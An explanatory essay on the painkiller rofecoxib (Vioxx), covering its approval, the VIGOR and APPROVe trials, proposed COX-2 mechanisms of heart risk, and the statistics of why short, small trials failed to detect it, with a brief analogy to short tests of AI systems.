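# Rofecoxib (Vioxx): the heart risk its early trials did not show, and what short tests of AI systems can miss

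## Rofecoxib from approval to withdrawal

Rofecoxib is a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, mainly to people with arthritis. Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004, after a three-year trial in which nearly twice as many people had heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events on the drug as on a placebo. By then more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib, and its sales in 2003 had reached $2.5 billion. In *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*, the Cleveland Clinic heart specialists Karha and Topol (2004) called this the largest prescription drug withdrawal in history.

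### A painkiller that would spare the stomach

Rofecoxib is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs block cyclooxygenase, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins. These chemicals contribute to pain and inflammation, so reducing them relieves both.

The stomach also needs prostaglandins, which help protect its lining. A drug that cuts their production throughout the body leaves the lining less protected, and some users develop ulcers, which can bleed or break through the stomach wall. El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues (2022), in *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, date clear evidence of stomach damage from long-term use to 1938 and note that none of the NSAIDs that companies developed up to the 1960s solved the problem.

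A way around this problem appeared when several research groups found that cyclooxygenase comes in two forms. Cyclooxygenase-1 (COX-1) is always present in the stomach lining and in platelets, the blood cells that clump together to start a clot. Cells make cyclooxygenase-2 (COX-2) mainly in response to inflammation. Researchers inferred that NSAIDs relieve inflammation by blocking COX-2 and hurt the stomach by blocking COX-1, an idea El-Malah and colleagues call the COX-2 hypothesis. If so, a drug that blocked only COX-2 should ease joint pain without harming the stomach. In early experiments consistent with this, two trial compounds, SC-58125 and NS-398, reduced the prostaglandins that an irritant had provoked without changing the stomach's normal production or damaging its lining.

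Drugs built on this idea are COX-2 inhibitors, or coxibs. Celecoxib (Celebrex) reached the market first, in February 1999, and rofecoxib came second.

### Five years on the market

Merck applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of rofecoxib on 23 November 1998. The FDA gave the application a priority review, a six-month timetable for drugs that might offer a significant advantage over existing ones. It approved the drug on 20 May 1999, according to its *Drug Approvals for May 1999* (1999); some accounts say 21 May, the day the agency announced the approval. The approval covered osteoarthritis (the common, degenerative kind of arthritis), short-term pain in adults and menstrual pain.

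At approval, there was good evidence that rofecoxib relieved pain but only suggestive evidence that it was easier on the stomach. In two trials, doctors examined patients' stomachs with an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera, and found ulcers in fewer people on rofecoxib than on ibuprofen. But the FDA (1999) pointed out in its announcement that ulcers without symptoms often heal without special treatment, so these findings could not establish whether rofecoxib prevented serious bleeding. The agency wrote that it "hoped" for fewer such side effects, asked for larger studies, and kept the usual NSAID stomach warning on the label. In the approval letter, the FDA (1999) told Merck that it would regard advertisements claiming fewer serious stomach events as false or misleading unless adequate trials had shown the difference.

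Nobody involved in the approval seems to have paid much attention to heart risk. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the original safety data covered about 5,000 patients on rofecoxib and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

Merck sought the missing proof of stomach safety in a large trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), which enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001) describes the trial's purpose as obtaining "definitive proof" that rofecoxib was safer for the stomach than a standard NSAID, and a new label reflecting that. The company released the results in March 2000 and, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*, submitted the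 study to the agency that June. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer ulcers and bleeds than patients on naproxen, but more heart attacks. An argument began over whether rofecoxib had caused the extra heart attacks or naproxen had prevented some.

The FDA's outside advisers on arthritis drugs discussed the trial on 8 February 2001. The FDA approved the new label fourteen months later, on 11 April 2002, and on the same day approved rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis as well (FDA, *Drug Approvals for April 2002*, 2002). Merck therefore told doctors about the heart findings and the new use in the same letter. In it, the company's vice president John Yates (2002) repeated the label's advice to be cautious with patients who had a history of ischaemic heart disease (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) and not to prescribe 50 mg a day, the VIGOR dose, for long-term use. He also repeated the label's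 statement that the significance of the heart findings was "unknown".

Rofecoxib kept selling while the argument continued. It had brought in about $400 million in its first year, according to El-Malah and colleagues, and in 2000 it had the largest advertising budget of any drug on the market. American pharmacies filled about 105 million prescriptions for it between its approval and August 2004, and patients in other countries took it too. On 5 August 2004, eight weeks before the withdrawal, the FDA's *Deputy Division Director Review and Basis for Approval Action* (2004) covered its use in a new group of patients, children as young as two with juvenile rheumatoid arthritis.

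Merck withdrew rofecoxib because of the results of APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), a trial that tested whether three years of the drug would stop bowel polyps, growths that can turn cancerous, from coming back. The trial had 2,600 patients and, unlike VIGOR, a placebo group. Its safety board decided to halt it because patients taking rofecoxib had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking placebo. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004, met its officials the next day, and announced the withdrawal on 30 September. The European Medicines Agency's *EMEA statement following withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)* (2004) gives the same date.

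In its letter to doctors that day, Merck said it could have kept selling the drug with a revised label, but that patients had alternatives and withdrawal was the responsible course. Merck also described the extra risk as "beginning after 18 months of treatment". This claim became famous, and other researchers disputed it.

Trials of other coxibs soon showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes than placebo as well, and the FDA reviewed the whole class with its advisers in February 2005. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, the FDA drug-safety scientist Graham (2004) estimated that there had been 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases in the United States from rofecoxib. More than 27,000 lawsuits followed, and in November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the litigation, without admitting fault. The FDA (2022) did not formally withdraw its approvals of the drug until 13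 September 2022, when it did so at Merck's request.

### How a trial measures harm

The dispute over rofecoxib turns on a few statistical terms, and an invented trial is the easiest way to learn them.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new pill for sore knees causes heart attacks. It runs a randomised trial, in which a computer assigns each of 2,000 people at random to the pill or to a placebo that looks the same. Random assignment should make the two groups similar, apart from chance differences, in age, smoking, blood pressure and even things nobody recorded. The company needs the placebo group because heart attacks are common, and some people on the pill would have had one anyway. If the second group took another active drug instead, the company would learn how the two drugs differ but could not be sure which one was responsible for the difference.

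Doctors' judgement can still affect what counts as a heart attack. To guard against this, trials use a committee of experts who do not know which pill the patient took (a "blinded" committee), and an event is "confirmed" once the committee accepts it. The relevant events in the rofecoxib trials are thrombotic events, which are illnesses caused by a blood clot. The main ones are heart attack and ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain.

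Now suppose each group has 1,000 people and the company follows all of them for two years, so each group contributes 2,000 person-years. One person-year is one person observed for one year, or two people observed for six months each. The unit is useful because people in real trials drop out at different times. Over the two years, 20 people on placebo and 30 people on the pill have a heart attack.

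The background rate is how often the event happens in comparable people who do not take the pill. Here it is 20 heart attacks in 2,000 person-years, or 1 per 100 person-years. The rate on the pill is 1.5 per 100 person-years. The relative risk is the rate on the pill divided by the background rate, which is 1.5, so heart attacks were 50% more frequent on the pill. There were 10 excess events, meaning events beyond the number expected at the background rate.

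How far should the company trust that 1.5? A second trial of the same pill would give a somewhat different figure, since luck plays a part in who falls ill and when. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that the data leave reasonably compatible with the result. For two groups with equal person-years, with *a* events in one and *b* in the other, a common approximation finds the two ends of the interval like this:

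relative risk × exp(±1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

With 30 heart attacks in one group and 20 in the other, the relative risk is 1.5 and the interval runs from 0.85 to 2.64. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the company has not shown that its pill is harmful. It has not shown that the pill is safe either, because a pill that doubles the risk would also fit these data. With ten times as many people and ten times as many heart attacks, 300 against 200, the relative risk is still 1.5, but the interval narrows to 1.25 to 1.79 and "no effect" is no longer a plausible explanation. The interval narrows because there are more heart attacks, so a trial can enrol thousands of people and still be nearly uninformative about heart attacks if only a handful of them have one.

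Merck designed VIGOR to test whether rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach events than naproxen. In the figures that Yates sent to doctors, 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen had such an event, for example an ulcer with symptoms or a bleed. The relative risk was 0.46, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.64. The whole interval is below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the benefit.

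A relative risk for a whole trial combines everything that happened from the first day to the last, so it does not show whether the risk changed during the trial. The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it, at a given time since they began taking the drug. It can be constant or rise as exposure continues. The hazard ratio is the version of relative risk that statisticians use when they analyse when each event happened as well as how many there were.

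### Slow to begin, or hard to see

The company with the knee pill knows that its trial had ten excess heart attacks, but two different patterns of risk could have produced them. The pill may have raised the hazard by half from the first day, or it may have left the hazard unchanged for a year and then doubled it.

| Heart attacks per 1,000 people | Placebo | Pill, constant hazard | Pill, rising hazard |
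|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Second year | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Both years | 20 | 30 | 30 |

If the company had stopped the trial after six months, it would have expected 5 heart attacks on placebo. On rofecoxib, it would have expected 7 or 8 if the added risk was constant, or 5 if the risk rose over time. That difference would have been too small to distinguish the two cases, and in either one the company would probably have reported no sign of a problem.

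The remedy depends on whether the hazard is constant or rising. Under a constant hazard, the company needs more people. A six-month trial with 20,000 people in each group would give about 150 heart attacks against 100, and the confidence interval for the ratio would run from 1.16 to 1.93, which is enough to show the harm. Under this rising hazard, the expected result of the same trial is 100 heart attacks in each group. The company would need a longer trial rather than a larger one, because there are no extra heart attacks to detect in the first six months.

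The harm from rofecoxib may have been slow to begin, or it may only have been hard to see in small, short studies. In its letter, Merck points to a delay of a year and a half. Karha and Topol reply that in VIGOR the rofecoxib and naproxen groups had begun to diverge within 30 days. If the harm was slow to begin, the trials before approval, which lasted three to six months, could not have caught it at any size, and it is hard to blame anyone for missing it in 1999. If it began early, larger trials could have found it, and perhaps a careful pooling of the small ones could have too. Anyone who tests a product briefly and then releases it for years of use, including developers of AI systems, faces the same choice between a bigger test and a longer one.

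## How blocking COX-2 can cause heart attacks

How soon rofecoxib's harm began depends partly on how the drug causes heart attacks. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, some of which would raise the risk within days and others only after months or years. These mechanisms give a rough idea of what a trial should find.

### A brake on clotting

A heart attack usually begins with a plaque, a fatty deposit in the wall of an artery that feeds the heart. If the plaque breaks open, platelets stick to the damaged spot and to each other, and the clot they form can block the artery.

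Two chemicals influence how far clotting goes. Platelets release thromboxane A2, which recruits more platelets and narrows the vessel. Blood vessels release prostacyclin, which helps keep platelets from clumping and widens the vessel. Cells make both from arachidonic acid, a fatty acid stored in their membranes. Cyclooxygenase converts it into an intermediate, which other enzymes turn into thromboxane in platelets and prostacyclin in vessel walls.

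Mature platelets contain only COX-1, so a drug that blocks COX-2 and spares COX-1 doesn't reduce the thromboxane they make. But if the body makes much of its prostacyclin with COX-2, the same drug reduces prostacyclin's ability to limit clotting. A clot that would have stayed small may then grow until it blocks an artery.

Grosser, Fries and FitzGerald (2006) explain in *Biological basis for the cardiovascular consequences of COX-2 inhibition* that prostacyclin restrains platelets whatever has activated them, and that thromboxane is only one of the triggers. They therefore call the common description of a tipped balance between the two chemicals misplaced. They also point to mice that lack the prostacyclin receptor, which do not form clots spontaneously but clot more readily than normal mice when something provokes it. If people respond in the same way, rofecoxib makes clots that start for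 other reasons more dangerous but does not start them, and the people in most danger are those already prone to clotting.

### What researchers knew before approval

The first human evidence came from the laboratory of Garret FitzGerald, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Prostacyclin does not last long in the body, so his group measured one of its breakdown products in urine. McAdam and colleagues (1999), in *Systemic Biosynthesis of Prostacyclin by Cyclooxygenase (COX)-2*, gave volunteers 100, 400 or 800 mg of celecoxib, or 800 mg of ibuprofen, which blocks both forms of the enzyme.

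| Measurement | Ibuprofen | Celecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Platelet clumping provoked by arachidonic acid | down 83% | down 12% |
| Thromboxane product in blood serum | down 95% | down 7% |
| Thromboxane product in urine | down 70% | down 20% |
| Marker of COX-2 activity in blood | down 93% | down 83% |
| Prostacyclin product in urine | down | down |

Celecoxib blocked COX-2 about as well as ibuprofen did and had little effect on platelets, as its designers intended. It also lowered prostacyclin, which was harder to explain. Researchers had found only COX-1 in blood vessel lining cells grown in still fluid, which suggested that COX-1 made the prostacyclin. If so, celecoxib should not have reduced it. McAdam and colleagues concluded that COX-2 is a major source of prostacyclin in healthy people. To explain the cell cultures, they cited an earlier experiment in which fluid flowing smoothly over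 such cells made them produce more COX-2, as flowing blood might do in the body.

Rofecoxib had a similar effect. In a study that Merck helped fund, 36 healthy older adults took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, the older NSAID indomethacin, or a placebo for two weeks. Both drugs lowered the amount of prostacyclin product in urine, rofecoxib by about half, but only indomethacin reduced the platelets' thromboxane. A journal accepted the paper in December 1998, five months before the FDA approved rofecoxib.

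The wording of that paper later became an issue in the lawsuits. In internal emails disclosed in the litigation, Merck officials discussed softening the researchers' suggestion that the drug might promote clots, and the researchers changed the manuscript at Merck's request. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), a BMJ article, also drew on court documents of this kind. Its authors had worked for plaintiffs in the litigation, and a critic replied that the article sounded like a plaintiff lawyer's opening statement.

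By May 1999 researchers knew that COX-2 inhibitors lowered a sign of prostacyclin production in people, and that mice unable to respond to prostacyclin clotted more easily. They did not know whether this would cause heart attacks. Some argued that the body's other defences against clotting, especially nitric oxide, a gas that also relaxes blood vessels, would make up for the loss. Grosser and colleagues criticise the manufacturers for not then studying the proposed mechanism. FitzGerald, one of those colleagues, was defending his own hypothesis, but the criticism seems fair. The evidence was too weak to keep a drug off the market, but it was a good reason to count heart attacks carefully in the next trial.

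### The dispute over where prostacyclin comes from

FitzGerald's account relies heavily on urine, and the kidney makes prostacyclin of its own. Mitchell and Kirkby (2018), in *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, argue that the urine tests mostly reflected the kidney's output, and that COX-1 makes the prostacyclin in the rest of the body's arteries. (Jane Mitchell declares in the review that she has been a consultant and expert witness in cases about NSAIDs.)

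Their main evidence comes from mice bred to lack either COX-1 or COX-2. Arteries from mice without COX-1 released almost no prostacyclin, while arteries from mice without COX-2 released about the normal amount. Prostacyclin levels in the animals' blood followed the same pattern. COX-2 became the main source only when the researchers induced severe inflammation throughout the body. Kirkby, Zaiss and colleagues (2013), in *LC-MS/MS Confirms That COX-1 Drives Vascular Prostacyclin*, likewise found COX-2 mainly outside the blood vessels.

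FitzGerald's side replies that if vessels need flowing blood to keep producing COX-2, the enzyme may disappear once researchers cut out an artery to study it. Grosser and colleagues add that prostacyclin infused into people's blood does show up in their urine, and that the human gene sequence for COX-2 was first isolated from unstimulated vessel-lining cells. Mitchell and Kirkby answer the point about flow with measurements from the blood of living mice, where prostacyclin still depended on COX-1.

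Clotting experiments support parts of both accounts. In *Cell-Specific Gene Deletion Reveals the Antithrombotic Function of COX1*, researchers injured the carotid artery of mice and timed how long a clot took to block it. The artery blocked sooner in mice whose vessel lining lacked COX-1, which fits Mitchell and Kirkby's view that COX-1 matters there, but it also blocked sooner in mice whose vessel lining lacked COX-2. When both the lining and the platelets lacked COX-1, the artery made over 80% less prostacyclin but took longer than normal to block, apparently because the loss of the platelets' thromboxane more than compensated.

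Other mouse experiments give less support to the clotting explanation. *Thrombosis Is Reduced by Inhibition of COX-1* found that blocking COX-2 had no effect on clotting in a short-term test, and suggested that fluid retention and blood pressure might explain the heart attacks better.

The more recent *Widening the Prostacyclin Paradigm* describes both COX-1 and COX-2 as protective, through separate pathways, and identifies fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, as another important source of prostacyclin. It seems fairly certain that COX-2 protects the heart and blood vessels, but much less certain that it does so by making prostacyclin in the artery wall.

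### Blood pressure, fluid and plaque

COX-2 in the kidney helps control how much salt leaves the body and how much blood flows through the kidney. If a drug blocks it, the body can hold on to salt and water, which raises blood pressure and makes the heart work harder.

In the two-week study of rofecoxib, healthy volunteers on a fixed salt intake excreted less sodium during the first 72 hours, but the effect was temporary and their blood pressure did not change significantly. In the much longer APPROVe trial, a difference in blood pressure appeared early and lasted, and heart failure became more common on rofecoxib from about the fifth month (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*).

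Mitchell and Kirkby favour a mechanism that starts in the kidney and affects arteries elsewhere. When they and their colleagues blocked COX-2 in mice and healthy volunteers, blood levels of ADMA rose. ADMA inhibits the enzyme that makes nitric oxide in blood vessels. If this mechanism is right, the early reassurance about nitric oxide had a serious flaw, because the drug would reduce the nitric oxide that people expected to compensate for lost prostacyclin.

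The slowest route is the buildup of plaque in the arteries. In mice prone to high blood fats, removing the prostacyclin receptor made plaques start sooner and grow faster in their early stages. Grosser and colleagues think this happens because platelets and white blood cells become more active and interact more with the artery wall. The source of the prostacyclin is again in doubt, because the mouse study *COX-2 Protects against Atherosclerosis Independently of Local Vascular Prostacyclin* found that COX-2 slowed the disease without relying on prostacyclin from the arteries. The evidence for this route comes from mice, whereas doctors have measured the rise in blood pressure in patients.

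Bresalier and colleagues also mention the possibility that blocking COX-2 makes existing plaques less stable. This could cause heart attacks sooner than plaque growth would, at least in people who already have a lot of plaque.

### What each route predicts about timing

The routes would produce different patterns of heart attacks over time. The patterns below are approximate, and more than one route could operate in the same patient.

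| Route | When the change begins | Extra heart attacks and strokes | After stopping the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less prostacyclin to restrain clots | Hours to days | Begin early, at a roughly constant hazard | Fade quickly |
| Higher blood pressure and retained fluid | Days to weeks | Begin early, and may increase if pressure stays high | Mostly fade |
| Faster plaque growth | Months to years | Few at first, with a rising hazard | Continue, because the plaque remains |

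The ADMA route would fit in more than one row, since less nitric oxide could promote clots quickly and plaque slowly. The dispute over whether the prostacyclin comes from the kidney or the artery wall makes little difference to timing, because production falls soon after someone takes the drug either way.

Two trials provide good evidence that blocking COX-2 can cause heart attacks quickly through at least one route. They tested valdecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, in 462 and 1,636 patients who had just had heart bypass surgery. Patients first received parecoxib, an injected drug that the body converts into valdecoxib. Treatment lasted only 10 days in one trial and 14 in the other, but Grosser and colleagues report that heart attacks and strokes were about three times as common as on placebo in the pooled results. Plaque could hardly have grown enough in two weeks to explain the increase.

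But bypass surgery strongly activates the clotting system, so these patients were unusually vulnerable. Grosser and colleagues argue that the same mechanism would take longer to become apparent in healthier people. Suppose, for example, that a drug doubles the risk from the first day. Among 1,000 surgical patients, 20 might have a heart attack or stroke within two weeks without the drug, and 40 with it. With two groups of that size, the confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 1.17 to 3.42, so the harm is detectable. Among 1,000 healthier people who would normally have 10 events a year between them, the expected number in two weeks is about 0.4 without the drug and 0.8 with it. A trial of the same size could not detect that difference, although the drug doubles the risk in both populations.

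In the healthier group, the hazard is constant and the harm only appears to start late. Grosser and colleagues also suggest a different explanation, which they call risk transformation. Over months of treatment, raised blood pressure and growing plaque might turn a low-risk person into a high-risk one, so the hazard itself would rise. A trial in low-risk people would struggle to distinguish a constant hazard from a rising one because, like the short knee-pill trial, it would have too few early heart attacks. Following people after treatment ended would help, because plaque and clotting would then affect risk differently.

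Timing is even less useful for separating the effects of lost prostacyclin from those of raised blood pressure, since both begin early. Comparing patients who take aspirin with those who don't might help more. Low doses of aspirin block the platelets' COX-1 and so reduce thromboxane, which should offset some of the clotting risk but do little about blood pressure. In a trial of lumiracoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, the relative risk of heart attack compared with naproxen was 2.37 in patients not taking aspirin and 1.36 in those who were, which fits the clotting explanation. However, the trial was too small to be conclusive about heart attacks, and naproxen can interfere with aspirin. If it did so here, it would have raised the risk for aspirin users in the comparison group and made lumiracoxib look safer than it was.

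### Celecoxib and the rest of the class

If blocking COX-2 causes heart attacks, other drugs that block it should carry a similar risk. A risk found only with rofecoxib might instead come from something specific to that molecule. The clearest placebo-controlled test was a trial of celecoxib that, like APPROVe, aimed to prevent bowel polyps.

*Cardiovascular risk associated with celecoxib in a clinical trial* (2005) covers 2,035 patients followed for about three years. Blinded reviewers classified the non-fatal events. The main count combined heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and deaths from cardiovascular causes.

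| Treatment | Patients | Patients with an event | Hazard ratio against placebo (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 679 | 7 (1.0%) | |
| Celecoxib 200 mg twice a day | 685 | 16 (2.3%) | 2.3 (0.9 to 5.5) |
| Celecoxib 400 mg twice a day | 671 | 23 (3.4%) | 3.4 (1.4 to 7.8) |

The trial's safety board recommended stopping the drug early. The numbers are small, and the confidence interval for the lower dose includes 1. The count also includes heart failure, which fluid retention could cause without any clot, so the result does not establish the mechanism. Still, the risk rose with the dose, as one would expect if the drug was responsible. Counting the rofecoxib and valdecoxib trials, three drugs with different chemical structures had each done worse than placebo, which a flaw peculiar to rofecoxib cannot explain.

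No sharp line separates COX-2 inhibitors from other NSAIDs, because every NSAID blocks both COX-1 and COX-2 to some degree. Diclofenac, a much older drug, is on average about as selective for COX-2 as celecoxib. Grosser and colleagues explain that a drug must block more than 95% of the platelets' COX-1 before clotting changes, while even a partial loss of prostacyclin may matter. As a dose of ibuprofen wears off, its effect on platelets could therefore disappear while it is still suppressing prostacyclin, so ibuprofen may also raise the risk of clots.

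Mitchell and Kirkby conclude from two later trials, SCOT and PRECISION, that traditional NSAIDs including ibuprofen and naproxen carry at least as much cardiovascular risk as celecoxib. They make an exception for aspirin, which blocks the platelets' enzyme permanently and prevents heart attacks. If they are right, a trial comparing a COX-2 inhibitor with an older painkiller can show equal numbers of heart attacks even though both drugs are causing some of them.

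## Why the trials before approval could not show the risk

Most of the heart attack data Merck could give the FDA in 1998 came from comparing rofecoxib with older painkillers. Merck also had a comparison with placebo, which was the right one for detecting the heart risk but was far too small.

### What the FDA had to go on

Merck set out these early results again in January 2005, in a document for the FDA's advisers. They come from eight trials in about 5,400 people with osteoarthritis. Some trials lasted six weeks and others six months or more. Patients on rofecoxib took 12.5, 25 or 50 mg a day, about 25 mg on average, and the rest took a placebo or an older NSAID, mostly diclofenac or ibuprofen. (Kweder's figure of 5,000 patients on rofecoxib is higher than the number in these trials, probably because she included other studies, such as those of short-term pain.)

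Merck knew that rofecoxib lowered the level of a prostacyclin breakdown product in urine, so it counted serious clotting events across all eight trials. Some rofecoxib patients appear in both comparisons.

| Comparison | Group | Patients | Person-years | Patients with an event | Rate per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With placebo | Rofecoxib | 2,253 | 516 | 14 | 2.71 |
| | Placebo | 711 | 156 | 4 | 2.57 |
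| With older NSAIDs | Rofecoxib | 3,357 | 1,657 | 34 | 2.05 |
| | Older NSAIDs | 1,564 | 706 | 16 | 2.27 |

The relative risk against placebo was 1.06, but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.34 to 3.23. The placebo patients stayed on placebo for only 11 weeks on average, and four of them had an event. Even if rofecoxib had doubled the event rate in these trials, Merck could not have ruled out chance. About 27 patients on the drug would have had an event instead of 14, and the interval would have run from about 0.7 to 5.8, which includes 1.

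The comparison with older NSAIDs had more events and gave a relative risk of 0.92 (confidence interval 0.50 to 1.67). That is decent evidence that rofecoxib was not twice as dangerous as the other drugs. But diclofenac, one of those drugs, is about as selective for COX-2 as celecoxib, so it may cause heart attacks too.

Few patients took rofecoxib for long. Of the 3,357 patients in the comparison with older NSAIDs, 1,169 were still in follow-up at six months and 786 at a year.

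The event reports were also less reliable than those in later trials, because they came from the doctors running the trials and no blinded committee checked them. Mistaken diagnoses tend to hide a harm. If 10 people on placebo and 20 on a drug have real heart attacks, and doctors wrongly diagnose 10 more in each group, the counts become 20 and 30, and a doubled risk appears to be only 1.5 times as high. Merck set up blinded committees in the second half of 1998, too late for these trials. It planned to pool events from many studies because it expected single trials to be too small for detailed analysis.

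The trials also left out some of the people in most danger. According to BTW Media, a recent heart attack, stroke or bout of unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack) could disqualify a patient, and many trials restricted low-dose aspirin. About 8% of the patients still had a history of symptomatic artery disease. But if rofecoxib mainly makes clots worse in people already prone to them, the results would understate the danger to the sicker patients who later took it.

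The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reports that the FDA's medical reviewers found it hard to reach meaningful conclusions from so few events, with such varied doses and lengths of treatment, and that the review documents outlined a need for more studies. BTW Media adds that in some summaries the reviewers saw more clotting events on rofecoxib than on placebo, but no clear increase with dose. The raw numbers meant little because the groups had unequal exposure. In Merck's count, the rofecoxib patients had 14 events against 4 in the comparison group, but they also contributed more than three times as many person-years.

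Kweder's statement that the original data showed no increase in heart attacks is therefore accurate but not very informative. Graham testified at the same hearing (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck and Vioxx*, 2004) that before approval, a Merck trial called study 090 had found nearly seven times the heart attack risk on low-dose rofecoxib, and that the first label did not mention it. Both statements could be right if study 090 had few heart attacks. For example, seven heart attacks against one, in groups of equal size, would give a risk ratio of 7 with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 57. When a company runs several small trials, one of them may well produce a ratio like that by chance. Such a result would be a good reason to run a larger trial, but it would be weak evidence that the drug raised the risk sevenfold.

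### How many events a trial needs

When deciding how large a trial must be, statisticians usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. If the drug has the effect they are looking for, such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting it, and if the drug has no effect, the trial has a 5% chance of appearing to find one.

The calculation builds on the confidence interval formula for the knee pill, where the uncertainty in the logarithm of the relative risk was √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). If the two groups have *d* events between them, split about equally, this becomes √(4/*d*). For the interval to exclude 1, the logarithm of the observed relative risk must be at least 1.96 times that uncertainty away from zero. A drug whose true effect was exactly that large would fall short in half of all trials, through bad luck. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% requires a further 0.84. Solving for *d* gives:

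events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln relative risk)²

For a doubled hazard, this is 31.36 / 0.48, or about 65 events in the two groups together.

The time a trial needs to collect 65 events depends on the background rate. In the placebo group of the later APPROVe trial, 26 people had a confirmed event in 3,327 person-years, a rate of 0.78 per 100 person-years. A drug that doubled the risk would raise this to 1.56, so the average across equal drug and placebo groups would be 1.17. At that rate, 65 events take about 5,600 person-years.

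A six-week trial of 1,000 people provides about 115 person-years of data. Even if the drug doubles the risk, the expected number of events in the trial is between one and two. The company would need 48 such trials to reach its target.

Smaller effects need much more data, because the logarithm of the relative risk is squared.

| True relative risk | Events needed | Person-years needed | Equivalent six-week trials of 1,000 people |
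|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 65 | 5,600 | 48 |
| 1.43 | 245 | 26,000 | 224 |
| 1.3 | 456 | 51,000 | 440 |

The middle row is included because a later pooled analysis of placebo-controlled rofecoxib trials estimated a 43% increase in clotting events or death by September 2004 (Medical Xpress, 2009). If the true increase was closer to 43% than to a doubling, the early trials were even less able to detect it than they appear. Their comparison with placebo had 672 person-years in total, most of them on rofecoxib, which made it weaker than an equal split would have.

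According to their doctors' unchecked reports, the patients in those trials had events at more than three times the placebo rate in APPROVe. If all those reports were accurate, Merck would have needed fewer person-years than the table gives. It would still have needed at least 65 events, and the comparison with placebo had 18.

Merck would have found it hard to run a big enough trial before approval. To detect a doubled hazard, it would have needed about 5,600 people for a year, fewer than the 8,076 it enrolled in VIGOR, which began in January 1999. But half of the 5,600 would have had to take a placebo for a year despite painful joints, and many would have dropped out. Detecting a relative risk of 1.3 would have taken about 51,000 people for a year, which is hard to imagine for a painkiller not yet on the market.

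### Why a common illness hides a harm

In this calculation, a trial needs less data to detect a doubled hazard when heart attacks are more common. If the background rate were 3 per 100 person-years instead of 0.78, about 1,450 person-years would be enough. The calculation therefore doesn't explain why people say that rofecoxib's harm was hard to see because heart attacks are common.

The calculation keeps the relative risk the same. If we instead keep the number of injured people the same, the harm is much harder to detect when the illness is common. Suppose a drug causes 10 extra cases of some illness for every 10,000 person-years of use. If the illness normally strikes one person in a million each year, we would expect only about 0.01 cases in that time without the drug, so doctors would become suspicious after two or three.

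Now suppose the drug causes the same number of extra cases, but they are heart attacks and strokes, which have a background rate of 0.78 per 100 person-years. We'd expect 78 cases without the drug and 88 with it. Chance alone often moves a count of 78 up or down by about nine, so 88 would not be unusual. A trial would need about 260,000 person-years to detect this difference with 80% power.

Individual doctors also have trouble linking a heart attack to a drug, because when a 65-year-old with arthritis has one, age, smoking or high blood pressure already seems to explain it. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, similarly argues that a heart attack is harder to connect to one drug than a rare event is. He thinks this only partly excuses Merck, because people with rheumatoid arthritis have more heart disease than most people and the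 company could have prepared to monitor it.

Graham's testimony lists drugs withdrawn with the help of his research, and many of them caused conspicuous injuries. The diabetes drug Rezulin caused acute liver failure, the weight-loss combination fen-phen damaged heart valves, and the antibiotic Omniflox caused haemolytic anaemia, in which red blood cells break down too quickly. Few patients would have developed these conditions by coincidence soon after starting a new pill.

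His list also includes phenylpropanolamine, a decongestant and diet aid linked to bleeding strokes in young women. Strokes are common but rare at that age, so a small number of cases stood out. The blogger Cremieux puts the risk at 1 in 107,000 women who used it and considers the evidence weak, partly because researchers relied on stroke patients' memories of what they had taken. By comparison, a drug that doubled the APPROVe placebo rate would cause an extra heart attack or stroke in about one user in 130 each year. A much smaller risk can attract attention sooner if it affects people who are not expected to get ill.

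### More people or more time

As with the knee pill, extra people can make up for a short trial only if the hazard is constant. The table below compares three trials of about 5,600 person-years each, with half the patients in each trial on placebo and a background rate of 0.78 per 100 person-years. In the constant case, the drug doubles the hazard from the first day. In the rising case, it has no effect for 18 months and then doubles the hazard. This is an illustration, since researchers dispute whether rofecoxib's risk had any such delay.

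| Trial | Events on placebo | Events on drug, constant hazard | Events on drug, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,500 people for six weeks | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| 5,600 people for one year | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| 1,870 people for three years | 22 | 44 | 33 |

With the rising hazard, the two shorter trials would not detect the risk, and even the three-year trial could easily miss it. Its expected result, 33 events against 22, gives a confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.57, which includes 1 (no added risk), because the first 18 months dilute the later effect. The researchers could count only events after month 18, but they would then need about 3,700 people to collect the 65 events. They would also have to choose the cut-off before seeing the results, because event counts drift apart and together by chance. Someone who looks for the month when two groups separate will usually find one, even if the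 hazard was constant throughout.

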